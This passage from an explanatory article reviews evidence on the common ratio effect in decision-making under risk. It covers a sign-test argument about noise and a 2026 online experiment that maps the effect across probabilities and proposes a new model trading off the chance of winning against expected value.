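This is the strongest evidence that some people's preferences really do flip, since it doesn't rely on comparing group averages or on symmetric noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also argue that symmetric noise may be less common than the sign test requires. If noise in choices were symmetric, their method would always reach a conclusion, but it reached none in 10.5% of cases here and in between 23% and 43% of cases in three other datasets. That evidence is about choices, however, and errors in valuations could behave differently.

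Three pairs of choices can't show how widespread the common ratio effect is. The students saw prizes and probabilities like those earlier researchers had used, which were the ones most likely to produce the effect.

### Varying the probabilities

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) map the effect over a wider range in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. They note that 48 of the 143 earlier designs (34%) used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, with *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.25. In those designs, the share of people showing the common ratio pattern exceeded the share showing the reverse by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 19 points in the others. Blavatskyy and colleagues had also found that the effect was more likely when *r* was low.

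The new experiment had 2,102 online participants and 20 combinations of *p* and *r*. Participants saw a guaranteed sum, such as $24, and used a price list to find the prize that would make an 80% chance of winning it as good as the guaranteed sum. They did the same with scaled-down probabilities. A person with a common ratio preference needs a smaller prize when the probabilities are small.

On average, participants showed this preference when *r* was 0.1 or 0.2. It weakened as *r* rose and disappeared at 0.5 and 0.8, while the value of *p* made little difference. This helps to reconcile the earlier results, because the 2024 experiment used *r* values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, some of which produce little effect. Even in that experiment, participants with an *r* of 0.2 and a *p* of 0.8 showed a significant common ratio preference on both kinds of price list.

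The researchers then checked the valuations against choices. Noise exaggerates the common ratio effect when most people prefer the safer option and hides it when most prefer the riskier one, so the researchers balanced the two cases. For each *p* they picked three prizes they expected to be too small to draw most people to the riskier option and three they expected to be large enough. The choices, like the valuations, showed a common ratio effect at small values of *r* that faded at large ones. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from the price lists, though how much less likely depends on how well the upward and downward distortions cancelled.

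The experiment also tested expected utility in a way that doesn't involve scaling. Under expected utility, someone who is indifferent between $27 for sure and a 90% chance of $35 should also be indifferent between either of them and a mixture of the two. For example, a 90% chance of getting the sure $27 and a 10% chance of playing the gamble gives a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35. But participants tended to prefer mixtures, and more strongly when *p* and *r* were small.

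The combination of preferences that McGranaghan and colleagues found over much of the range violates expected utility. Prospect theory and the other leading alternatives don't produce it either, because with the parameters that researchers usually assume, they imply a common ratio preference for every *p* and *r*.

The researchers propose a new model in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against the expected value of what they would win. Under this model, a mixture is attractive because it keeps a high chance of winning and adds some chance of a larger prize. The researchers built the model after seeing the results, so they still need to test whether it predicts indifference points in a new experiment. It may also describe relatively few individuals well. The most common combination of preferences accounted for only 15% of observations, and about half of the variation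 in people's valuations was noise.
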